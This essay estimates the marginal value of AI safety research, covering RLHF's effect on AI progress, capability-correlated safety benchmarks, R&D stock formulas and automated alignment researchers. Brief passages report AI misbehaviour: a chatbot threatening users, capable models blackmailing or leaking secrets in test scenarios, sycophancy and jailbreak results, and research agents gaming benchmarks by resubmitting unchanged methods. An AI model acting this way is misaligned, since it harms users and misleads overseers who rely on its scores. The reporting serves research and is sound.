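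Averages are also a poor guide to individual projects, because a few papers speed up AI far more than the rest. People trying to make AI safe wrote some of those papers.

### Did RLHF speed up commercial AI?

In a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended his work on RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. He had wanted to get a basic method working so that researchers could move on to its harder failures, such as answers that look right to the people judging them but aren't. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, build directly on RLHF.

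He thought his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI only slightly, because imitating good human answers worked nearly as well as RLHF and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He guessed that it had made AI progress a few tenths of a percent faster between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days nearer.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and he believed RLHF was almost the only difference between it and the much less popular GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and that at least half of this was due to RLHF. He also didn't accept that others would have developed RLHF anyway, since the only other company he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which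 had hired many of the same people.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was free and easy to use, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He cited comparisons between two OpenAI models, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, in which the RLHF model was only modestly better. Others in the discussion warned that the two models might have differed in more than their training method.

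Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and thought AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment did.

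At 2026 publication rates, Christiano's range for ChatGPT equals 19 to 77 safety papers, and Habryka's equals 154 to 307. If half of that harm is attributed to RLHF, its share is 77 to 154 papers on Habryka's figures. RLHF could plausibly have been as valuable to safety research as that many papers, because so much later safety work builds on it, but nobody has tried to measure this.

An analyst estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. In February Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened some of its users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't a viable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since older models without RLHF didn't repeat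 themselves the way Sydney did. Habryka agreed this was plausible but offered to bet against it.

RLHF later spread through the industry, which counts against Christiano's claim that it mattered little to profits but supports his claim that companies had every reason to develop it themselves. Academics also found a simpler alternative within months of Christiano's argument. RLHF therefore probably brought dangerous systems nearer by weeks, rather than days or years.

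Habryka was at least as worried about a harm that a count of weeks leaves out. He thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the companies then leading the field, and that regulation would be harder with both of them racing. One commenter replied that regulation might be easier, since large companies often welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, he was to blame for the harm. Christiano answered that most research only makes things happen sooner, and that this matters a lot. The critic's argument also fails because arriving sooner increases both the help and the harm. If RLHF arrived two years early, safety researchers had two extra years to use it and companies had two extra years to profit from it. Anyone who discounts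 the harm because it would have happened anyway has to discount the help too.

### Do more capable models score as safer?

Capabilities research would do less harm if it also made models safer. To test this, Ren and colleagues checked whether more capable models score better on safety benchmarks. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and medical questions, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.

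Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, 0% means there is no relation and −100% means the order is reversed. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

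| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
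| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to general capability. The result for MT-Bench is relevant to RLHF because the benchmark measures how well a model satisfies human preferences. People prefer competent answers, so training a model to please them may largely mean making it more competent.

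Small choices in how to measure a property can change the result completely. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score adds two things together:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

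Here p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence, and lower scores are better. A model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time has zero calibration error and a score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time is just as well calibrated, but it scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A company could therefore report a better Brier score as progress on honesty when its model had only become more accurate.

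*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary of the study, advises safety researchers to work on properties that don't improve with capability and leave the rest to capabilities researchers. This advice implies that mainstream research helps a good deal with some safety problems and makes others worse. The team doesn't think the net effect is lower risk, since a more truthful model may also know more about weapons.

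A commenter on the summary objected that a correlation shows how consistently scores rise with capability but not how far. If the best and worst models differ by only a point or two, a small safety improvement could easily outweigh the effect of capability. One member of the team agreed. The summary also acknowledges that correlations can change as models improve, as TruthfulQA's did, and that a high correlation may mean only that the benchmark doesn't measure what it was designed to. MT-Bench, for example, can't detect a model that hides its aims.

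The study also left out interpretability, the largest safety topic, because it had no well-established benchmarks. "Around half" therefore refers to benchmarks, and we can infer little from it about what share of safety research fails the differential test. The correlations also don't establish causation, since a company with enough money to build a very capable model can usually afford more safety training too.

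### Tests on newer models

The models in Ren's study are now old. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from 2024 and 2025, then added others for some tests. It measured capability with two knowledge tests. More capable models were better at completing customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But they were more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, so the correlation between capability and safety in those scenarios was −0.44. That correlation weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40 models. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 at first and 0.34 when the sample grew to 41 models.

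None of these safety figures is precise, and the changes between the smaller and larger groups could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once on each test. Their results also show how small samples can mislead, since two safety benchmarks appeared to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company made them, which suggests that developers' choices matter as well as capability.

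Other recent benchmarks mostly agree that capability doesn't reliably bring safety:

- *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' popularity with users and their tendency to avoid dangerous actions.
- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual lives, includes some of the newest. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable of 15 models by a clear margin, but its score for avoiding harm was barely above that of Kimi K2.6, a much less capable model. Claude Opus 4.8 was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and scored slightly worse on harm.
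- *LPS-Bench* (2026) is an exception. More capable models were generally safer when operating a computer through long tasks, though it excludes runs in which the model failed to carry out the task.

Across the ten models and ten languages in *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), higher scores on a knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). Subtracting each model's average and each language's average weakened the correlation to −0.03, so a model was no safer in the languages where it did unusually well on the knowledge test. But this subtraction also removes the differences between models, so more capable models may still be safer overall.

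The newer results give no reason to credit ordinary capabilities research with a general safety benefit that would offset the time it takes away. It may deserve some credit for particular properties, such as following instructions over a long task.

### When to subtract the harm

Whether mainstream research is good for safety is a different question from how much one more safety researcher would add. People often try to answer both with the same total.

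Suppose mainstream research has contributed 400 units of work to AI safety. It has also brought dangerous systems closer, so safety researchers will have time to do 600 fewer units. Its net effect on safety is −200 units. A funder deciding whether to pay for more mainstream research should use that net figure, or preferably an estimate for the particular project.

The stock a new researcher adds to is 1,400, because the mainstream tools still exist. The 600 units shouldn't be subtracted from it, because they are work that nobody has done yet and were never part of the stock. Subtracting them would leave 800, making the field look emptier than if nobody had counted mainstream research at all.

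If mainstream research will go ahead whatever a safety researcher does, its harms affect the value of her work only by changing what remains to be done and how long she has to do it. If dangerous systems arrive in eight years instead of ten, she can contribute eight person-years instead of ten. Other researchers also lose two years, so less will be done by then, which makes each year of her work more valuable. More capable systems may also create new problems to solve. The harm can therefore raise or lower the value of her career.

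Someone who could change what mainstream researchers do has to count the harm directly. Leech hoped that a large, respected academic field of alignment would replace some work on capabilities. But on the earlier figures, a researcher who decides not to write a typical mainstream paper prevents harm equal to at most 0.03 of a direct safety paper, and less if a colleague writes it instead. If she writes a direct safety paper in its place, almost all the benefit comes from the new paper. Only people whose work has an unusually large effect on capabilities would do much good just by stopping.

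A safety researcher should also subtract any harm from her own work, since that harm wouldn't happen without her. At 27 direct papers a month, bringing dangerous systems one day nearer loses a day of safety research, or about 0.9 of a direct paper. Christiano guessed that his work brought them a few days nearer over four years, which is roughly one day a year. His work therefore had to be worth about one direct paper a year to offset this, and RLHF alone makes it likely that it was. For someone who writes one ordinary safety paper a year, the same speed-up would cancel nearly all the benefit.

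## Adding up the years

The value of the next researcher depends on all the relevant work done so far, but most of the counts described earlier give one year's staff or papers. Economists who study research and development have a similar problem. They know what a company spent each year and want to know how much useful knowledge it has built up. Their usual solution treats knowledge like machinery that wears out:

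K(t) = (1 − d) × K(t − 1) + E(t)

K(t) is the stock at the end of year t, E(t) is the effort during that year, and d is the share of old work that stops being useful each year. If the stock is 1,000 person-years, d is 15%, and researchers add 300 person-years, the new stock is 850 + 300 = 1,150.

### How fast research loses its use

*Measuring the Returns to R&D* (Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen, 2009), a review of the economic literature, reports that almost all studies use this formula or a close relative. Most set d at 15%, largely because the economist Zvi Griliches settled on that figure in his early work. Estimates based on how long companies keep renewing their patents range from 10% to 25%, and those based on companies' market values range from 15% for pharmaceuticals to 36% for electrical products. An earlier paper by Hall with the same main title (2005) applied two methods to the same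 American manufacturers. One put the annual loss near zero and the other between 20% and 40%.

These rates measure how quickly a company stops profiting from its research. Companies lose part of that profit because competitors catch up, which doesn't make the knowledge less useful to everyone else. So 15% may be too high for AI safety research, most of which is public. But AI changes faster than most industries, and a defence built for the image classifiers of 2019 may do nothing to protect a chatbot.

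Citations are hard to interpret as evidence. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) found that about 62% of the papers cited in language-processing research were from the previous five years and about 17% were more than ten years old. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) found that the average age of references in AI fields fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022.

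However, researchers also cite recent papers because most papers are recent. Suppose a literature grows by 20% a year, its papers never become less useful, and authors cite them at random. About 60% of citations will then go to papers from the previous five years and 16% to papers more than ten years old, which is close to what Singh and colleagues found. Nguyen and Eger also attribute the trend to how quickly these fields produce new knowledge. The citation data are therefore compatible with a low d.

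### The conference papers as a stock

The number of safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026. With no loss, the stock is the sum of the yearly counts, 2,328. With a loss of 15% a year, it is about 2,010. The table compares these figures with those for the other papers the same conferences accepted.

| Annual loss | Stock of safety papers | Stock of other papers |
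|---|---|---|
| None | 2,328 | 53,466 |
| 15% | 2,012 | 37,810 |
| 30% | 1,756 | 28,070 |

A 15% annual loss removes 14% of the safety stock and 29% of the other stock. The safety stock loses less because three-quarters of its papers date from 2025 and 2026 and have had little time to become outdated. The other papers are older on average, but they still go back only to 2019. Mainstream research as a whole goes back decades, and a paper that loses 15% of its value each year keeps only 4% after 20 years. The choice of d therefore matters far more for the mainstream stock than for the safety stock.

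Delays matter more than loss in such a young field. The formula adds work to the stock in the year it is done, but other people need time to read it and build on it. One study that Hall and colleagues review found delays of 5 to 6 years before a company's own research raised productivity, and 7 to 11 years for research done elsewhere. Delays are probably shorter in machine learning, but even a one-year delay would cut the usable stock of safety papers in 2026 by 43%, from 2,328 to 1,329.

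### From one headcount to person-years

A headcount from a single year is enough to estimate a stock if the field has grown steadily. With growth of g a year and no loss,

stock = current effort ÷ ln(1 + g)

The 2025 count was 620 technical FTEs, with annual growth of 21%. Since ln 1.21 is about 0.19, the accumulated stock of work is 620 ÷ 0.19, or roughly 3,250 person-years. This stock grows at the same rate as the workforce and doubles every 3.6 years.

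If growth was 27% a year, as the 2022 headcount suggests, the stock is only about 2,600 person-years. Faster growth implies a smaller stock because fewer people would have been working in the past.

Loss has a larger effect here than it did for the conference papers, which roughly doubled in number each year. A loss of 15% a year adds about 0.16 to the denominator, which cuts the stock from 3,250 to about 1,760 person-years. The doubling time is still 3.6 years, because steady loss shrinks the stock without changing its growth rate. Hall and colleagues report a similar pattern for companies, where varying the loss rate d between about 8% and 25% made little difference to the estimated percentage by which output rises when the research stock grows by 1%.

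### What existed before the field began

Both totals leave out the statistics, verification and machine learning that existed before anyone worked on AI safety. Economists also need a starting stock, since their data seldom go back to a company's first research project. They usually divide the first year's spending by the sum of the loss rate and the growth rate. For the conference series, with a loss of 15% and growth of 21%, this gives 9 ÷ 0.36, or 25 papers, which is an estimate of the field's own earlier work and excludes anything it took from elsewhere.

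We can include borrowed work by measuring it in paper-equivalents, each worth as much to safety as one paper in the series. If safety researchers could draw on 100,000 older papers with an average relevance weight of 0.01, the starting stock is 1,000 paper-equivalents, and with a weight of 0.1 it is 10,000. Nobody has measured the starting stock, and the value we choose strongly affects how fast the stock appears to grow. The table ignores any loss from the stock.

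| Starting stock | Stock in 2025 | Stock in 2026 | Rise in the logarithm | Share of a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,329 | 2,328 | 0.56 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 2,329 | 3,328 | 0.36 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 11,329 | 12,328 | 0.08 | 12% |

Under logarithmic returns, a year's progress is the rise in the logarithm multiplied by *a*, the constant for how important and solvable the problem is. The same 999 papers therefore seem to produce nearly seven times as much progress with no starting stock as with 10,000 paper-equivalents. Anyone who adds a starting stock has to re-estimate *a* for the larger stock, just as solvability and headcount have to cover the same work.

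The starting stock can't be zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and the first safety paper would have been infinitely valuable. If the stock starts at 10,000 paper-equivalents, the last of the 2,328 papers is worth only 19% less than the first.

The starting stock also needs its own loss rate. At a loss of 15% a year, the 1996 work on sparse codes would have kept about 1% of its value by 2023, when safety researchers based their autoencoders on it. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) reports that the mathematics and linguistics papers cited in language-processing research are 13 years old on average, so foundations seem to stay in use longer than engineering results. After seven years, a starting stock of 10,000 would fall to about 3,200 at a 15% annual loss, or about 8,700 at 2%. The 2% rate is more plausible for statistics, and 15% may suit old techniques for particular models.

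Adding old and new work together also treats them as interchangeable, although no number of new safety papers could have replaced statistics. Hall and colleagues describe a variant that multiplies the two:

K(t) = K(t − 1)^σ × E(t)^(1 − σ)

Here σ is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5, a field with four times as much existing knowledge gets twice as much new knowledge from the same effort. Few researchers have used this version, and no one has estimated σ for AI safety.

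### When AI systems do the research

Person-years are also becoming a poor unit because AI systems now do part of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten problems to reduce in small open models. These included deception, invented facts and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

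For each problem, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote the code for it and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, whose test questions the agents never saw. Another AI system checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

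The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on another scored 40% overall. A method that failed to improve one of the benchmarks scored zero overall. They also excluded methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

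According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, and the human ideas closed 20%. The agents' lead over the best human idea was much smaller, at 20%.

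Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference, but they had all read the same survey of human research. When the team removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this was a single run. On that problem, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. The agents depended on existing human work, some of it in the public literature that safety researchers also use.

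People had also chosen the problems and built the benchmarks, work that seems harder to automate. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people and AI agents create benchmarks together and found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas.

### Counting AI labour once

This labour is a spillover from capabilities research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. The same system can also do harm by speeding up capabilities research.

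Counting AI labour by hours gives a very different answer from counting it by cost. Five agents working for 48 hours put in 240 hours, or 30 eight-hour working days. Each costs about $4 an hour in model fees, for a total of $960. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so $960 would have bought less than one day of human work. Neither figure includes the graphics chips.

The difference could be much larger than the headcount. Infobae (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. Over a year, that is about nine person-years per researcher, at 230 working days to the person-year. If the 620 people in the 2025 count used agents as heavily, they would add about 5,600 nominal person-years annually, more than the existing stock of 3,250. Converted at the $4 and $150 rates, the same work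 would add only 150 person-years.

A better measure is how much human work the agents save. In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If researchers hand over 100 three-hour tasks and the agents complete 46, they save 138 hours. If checking each of the 100 results takes half an hour, the net saving is 88 hours, regardless of how long the agents ran. OpenAI's success rate depends on which tasks its staff choose to delegate, so it may not apply to safety research.

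Another risk is counting the same contribution twice. Economists face this problem with company accounts, where the salaries of research staff can appear both as research spending and as ordinary labour. Several of the studies that Hall and colleagues review got noticeably different estimates once they removed the overlap. In AI safety, someone could count Claude's help twice by adding the agents' work to the year's effort and also giving the research that produced Claude a higher relevance weight because Claude helps with safety.

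The simplest rule is to count the agents' safety work in E(t), in the year they do it, and leave that benefit out of the weight on capabilities research. That weight can still cover methods that safety researchers borrow. An advantage of this rule is that it counts only the agents' safety work, although the same model may spend most of its time on something else. A count of papers needs no extra entry for agents, because it already includes any paper they help write.

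The work should also be discounted for errors that nobody catches. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the August study, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance. None of these became a reported result. Benchmarks make such cheating relatively easy to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks, where people and agents could both miss a systematic error and wrongly conclude that a system is safe. Work with such errors could add hours to the stock while making the problem worse.

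For this reason, AI labour should not go into a single total. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) recommends tracking experiments separately from conceptual research (which includes deciding what to measure) and from the engineering of particular systems. He expects experiments to be automated first because they need much the same abilities as capabilities research. Suppose the stock is 3,000 person-years of experiments and 250 of conceptual work, and agents add the equivalent of 3,000 more person-years of experiments. The total nearly doubles, but conceptual work stays at 250.

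## What the corrected figure says about one more researcher

The value of one more safety researcher depends on both the size of the effort stock and how mainstream research affects her work. If mainstream research does the same job as she does, counting it lowers the estimated value of her work, but if it makes her job easier, counting it can leave that estimate unchanged or even raise it.

### When mainstream work does the same job

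Two lines of research are substitutes if progress in one leaves less for the other to do. Suppose a safety team plans to build a detector for harmful requests, and a university group publishes one that works just as well. The team's plan is now worth very little. If all mainstream research were like this, we could simply add it to direct effort after applying the relevance weight. Write D for the stock of direct effort and I for the stock of mainstream effort. Under logarithmic returns,

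V = a ln(D + wI)

and the value of one more unit of direct effort is

dV/dD = a/(D + wI)

Counting only direct effort gives a/D, which is too high by a factor of 1 + wI/D. Suppose direct researchers have put in 3,000 person-years and mainstream researchers 15,000, and mainstream work has a weight of 0.2. Then wI is also 3,000, and the direct count makes the next researcher look twice as valuable as she is. For the 2026 conference papers, the weights borrowed from other sciences gave a factor between 1.6 and 2.7.

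### Can the solvability score absorb the error?

80,000 Hours has a defence for scoring direct effort alone. Its solvability score depends on how much of the remaining problem doubling direct effort would solve. If other groups have already tried many of the promising approaches, doubling direct effort will solve less, so the solvability score should be lower, which would offset leaving those groups out of the headcount.

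If wI is five times D, the stock is 6D, and doubling direct effort raises it to 7D. The gain is a ln(7/6), or 0.154a. Without mainstream research, the same doubling would have gained a ln 2, or 0.693a. The solvability figure therefore has to be 4.5 times lower than it would be without that research, a drop of 1.3 points on the 80,000 Hours scale.

The table shows each figure divided by each headcount. The correct value for the next person is a/(6D), or 0.167a/D.

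| Doubling covers | Headcount covers | Value of one more person |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effort (0.154a) | Direct effort (D) | 0.154a/D |
| All effort (0.693a) | All effort (6D) | 0.116a/D |
| All effort (0.693a) | Direct effort (D) | 0.693a/D |
| Direct effort (0.154a) | All effort (6D) | 0.026a/D |

The top two rows are slightly low because they average over a whole doubling, but either is close enough to use. 80,000 Hours also accepts a weighted count of all effort if the evaluator uses it for both factors. The third row is about four times too high. The last row is more than six times too low because the evaluator corrects for mainstream research twice.

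So the defence works if the evaluator lowers the solvability score. But 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score, and where a problem needs new techniques, the score usually rests on judgement. Neighbouring rows of its solvability table are a factor of ten apart, so a correction of 4.5 could easily be lost in rounding. Oesterheld also doubts that people usually use the definitions that make the three factors multiply correctly.

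Experts may also misunderstand the question. Someone who hears "if the field doubled" may imagine universities and companies doubling their work too, and give an answer close to 0.693a. It would be safer to ask how much more of the problem we would solve if twice as many people worked directly on AI safety and the rest of machine learning stayed as it is.

### Fitting the curve to past progress

An evaluator can look at what recent work has achieved instead of asking experts. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests comparing progress with resources at several points in a field's history and fitting a curve. This method can cancel the error from counting only direct work, at least for today's researchers.

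Suppose D is 1,000 person-years, wI is 5,000 and *a* is 600,000. A direct person-year now produces 600,000 ÷ 6,000 = 100 units of progress. An evaluator who leaves out mainstream research observes 100 units per person-year and counts a stock of 1,000, so she sets *a* at 100,000. Her constant and her stock are both one-sixth of the correct values, but she still correctly predicts that the next person-year will produce 100 units.

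The error returns when she uses her curve to predict the future:

| Change | D | wI | True value of the next person-year | Her prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Direct effort doubles | 2,000 | 5,000 | 86 | 50 |
| Mainstream effort doubles | 1,000 | 10,000 | 55 | 100 |
| Both double | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 50 |

A forecaster who counts only direct effort will think the stock has doubled when direct effort alone doubles, though it has grown by only a sixth, and she will see no change when mainstream effort alone doubles. Her predictions stay right only while both grow at the same rate, and recently they haven't. At the main conferences, the share of safety papers with no connection to a safety organisation or funder rose from under half in 2019 to 84% in 2026. A curve fitted to direct effort alone is therefore likely to overstate the value of future researchers.

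Even her estimate for today is wrong if she also credits direct researchers with mainstream researchers' results. Suppose direct researchers added 100 person-years last year, mainstream researchers added the equivalent of 500, and together they produced roughly 60,000 units. If she divides all 60,000 units by the 100 direct person-years, she gets 600 units per person-year, which is six times the correct figure.

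*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an older estimate that its author posted in July 2026, uses a version of this method, valuing a newcomer as a share of what the whole AI safety community has achieved. The author guesses that the community has reduced existential risk (here, the risk of human extinction) by between 0.01% and 2%. The author also guesses that it has 300 to 10,000 members, who have worked for an average of three to seven years and cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year each. These guesses put the cost of reducing the risk by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points, between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion.

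The upper figure of 10,000 people allows for research that applies to AI safety but isn't called that, while the risk reduction is supposed to count only what the AI safety community achieved. If the reduction is 1% and careers last five years at $110,000 a year, each basis point cost $5.5 million with 1,000 people and $55 million with 10,000. But if the other 9,000 people did anything useful, the reduction should be more than 1% in the second case.

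The method also assumes that a newcomer will achieve as much as the average person before her, but under logarithmic returns she will achieve less. If the stock has grown tenfold since the community began, the average person-year so far contributed about 2.6 times as much as the next one will.

### When mainstream work makes direct work more useful

Two inputs are complements if more of one makes the other more useful. A safety researcher working on deception needs models to study and software to run them. She gets most of both from mainstream research and could do very little without it.

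Economists often describe such relationships with this formula:

S = (αD^ρ + (1 − α)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of direct effort, and ρ describes how easily one kind of effort can replace the other. It can't be higher than 1, and lower values mean that replacing one with the other is harder. If we keep V = a ln S, one more unit of direct effort is worth

dV/dD = a × αD^(ρ−1) / (αD^ρ + (1 − α)I^ρ)

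With α = 0.5 and D = 1, this simplifies to a/(1 + I^ρ). If I is also 1, the value is 0.5a whatever ρ is. The table shows how the value changes when mainstream effort rises from 1 to 10.

| ρ | Relationship | Next unit of direct effort | Next unit of mainstream effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect substitutes | 0.09a | 0.09a |
| Near 0 | The two multiply | 0.5a | 0.05a |
| −1 | Strong complements | 0.91a | 0.009a |

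When ρ is 1, the formula is addition. The newcomer joins a stock that is now 5.5 times as large, so the value of her work is divided by 5.5.

When ρ is close to 0, S is the square root of D times I. Mainstream research then makes each direct researcher more productive, but it also moves the whole field further into diminishing returns. These effects cancel exactly because the logarithm of a product is a sum: ln S = 0.5 ln D + 0.5 ln I. Mainstream research adds to progress through its own term, without changing how much the next direct researcher adds.

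When ρ is −1, the scarcer input limits how much the other adds. With direct research (D) at 1, S stays below 2 however much mainstream research (I) there is. At I = 10, S is 1.82, so another mainstream paper adds little, while another direct researcher is worth almost twice as much as before.

A count of direct effort alone gives a value of a/D, or *a* in this example. That is 11 times too high for perfect substitutes, twice too high when the inputs multiply and only 10% too high for strong complements. In general, it is too high by a factor of

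1 + ((1 − α)/α) × (I/D)^ρ

When ρ = 1, this is the earlier factor of 1 + wI/D, with (1 − α)/α in place of w. The more strongly mainstream research complements direct work, the less error comes from leaving it out when valuing the next direct researcher.

*When causes multiply* applies the multiplying version to how a community should divide its money between two causes. The right split depends on each cause's output elasticity, the percentage by which the result improves when spending on that cause rises by 1%. If one cause has ten times the elasticity of the other, it should get ten times the money. In our example the elasticities are equal, so the two kinds of effort should get equal resources. Mainstream research already has ten times as much as direct work, so the next dollar should go to direct work.

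A commenter on that post objected that such effects matter little when nobody can change the large totals. For example, cutting the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9% would make malaria nets only a fraction of a percent more valuable, because the people they save would be slightly more likely to have a future. The same is true of mainstream machine learning. A donor could plausibly pay for 100 more direct researchers but couldn't noticeably change the amount of mainstream research, so she can treat I as fixed and ask only what direct effort adds.

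Money and people may also be complements. In the comments on "Against neglectedness", someone from 80,000 Hours suggested measuring a field's effective resources as funding^0.5 × talent^0.5. If funding quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same, each new researcher adds twice as much to effective resources. But the field's total effective resources have also doubled, so under logarithmic returns a new researcher is no more valuable overall.

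### Tools and duplicate projects

Nobody has estimated ρ for AI safety. A single value would be misleading anyway, because the same research can substitute for one person's work and complement another's. For example, a published detector for harmful requests makes the work of a team that was about to build one redundant, but helps an evaluator who wanted to use one.

Tools are the most likely complements to safety research. Better training software or a good open model to experiment on lets a safety researcher do more in a year without answering her question for her. Jaffe found that in other industries, companies with large research programmes gained the most from their neighbours' research, which is weak evidence for this.

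Duplicate projects are the clearest substitutes, but projects can be substitutes without being identical. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques with seven ways they might fail. Developers often combine techniques in the hope that one will work when another fails. If all of them fail in the same situations, the extra ones add no protection. For instance, two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. A mainstream technique that fails where existing ones do adds little to safety, even if it looks new.

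Parts of AI safety can also complement each other. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* described debate and amplification as substitutes. Both are ways of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, so it doesn't matter much if nobody works on one of them. But the commenter thought we probably need both alignment and robustness, and that progress on one can't make up for neglect of the other. Leech agreed that the balance of work between areas deserved attention. He could easily imagine a lot of progress on designing rewards doing harm without similar progress on getting systems to adopt the intended goals.

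Work on a problem may also be valuable only once the solution is complete. "Against neglectedness" gives vaccines as an example and safe AI as a possible one. A partly developed vaccine protects nobody, and every hour needed to finish it is equally necessary, so the usual argument about diminishing returns doesn't apply. Suppose a solution takes 10,000 person-years, and direct researchers have done 1,000 and can do another 4,800 before dangerous systems arrive. They will fall 4,200 short. If mainstream research contributes the equivalent of 5,000, they can finish, and their work, which would otherwise have been wasted, becomes valuable.

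Nobody knows how many person-years the solution will take in total. If the total is as likely to lie between 10,000 and 20,000 as between 20,000 and 40,000, and so on for every doubling, then the chance that the next person-year completes the solution is inversely proportional to the number already done, which gives the logarithmic curve again.

### Ranking causes and making plans

Todd pointed out to Leech that counting outside help changes a ranking of causes only if some causes receive more of it than others. Suppose the true stock of work is 2.7 times the counted stock for AI safety and twice the counted stock for preventing pandemics. If outside work is a substitute in both causes, the score on the 80,000 Hours scale falls by 0.86 points for AI safety and 0.60 for preventing pandemics. The gap between them changes by only 0.26 points, although both causes look much less promising than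 before.

Todd added that the effect should be larger for causes that look very small. If two causes each receive outside help worth 1,000 researchers, counting that help multiplies the total effort by 11 for a cause with 100 direct researchers, but by only 1.1 for one with 10,000. He thought counting outside help would probably make AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, but maybe not relative to global priorities research, another very small field.

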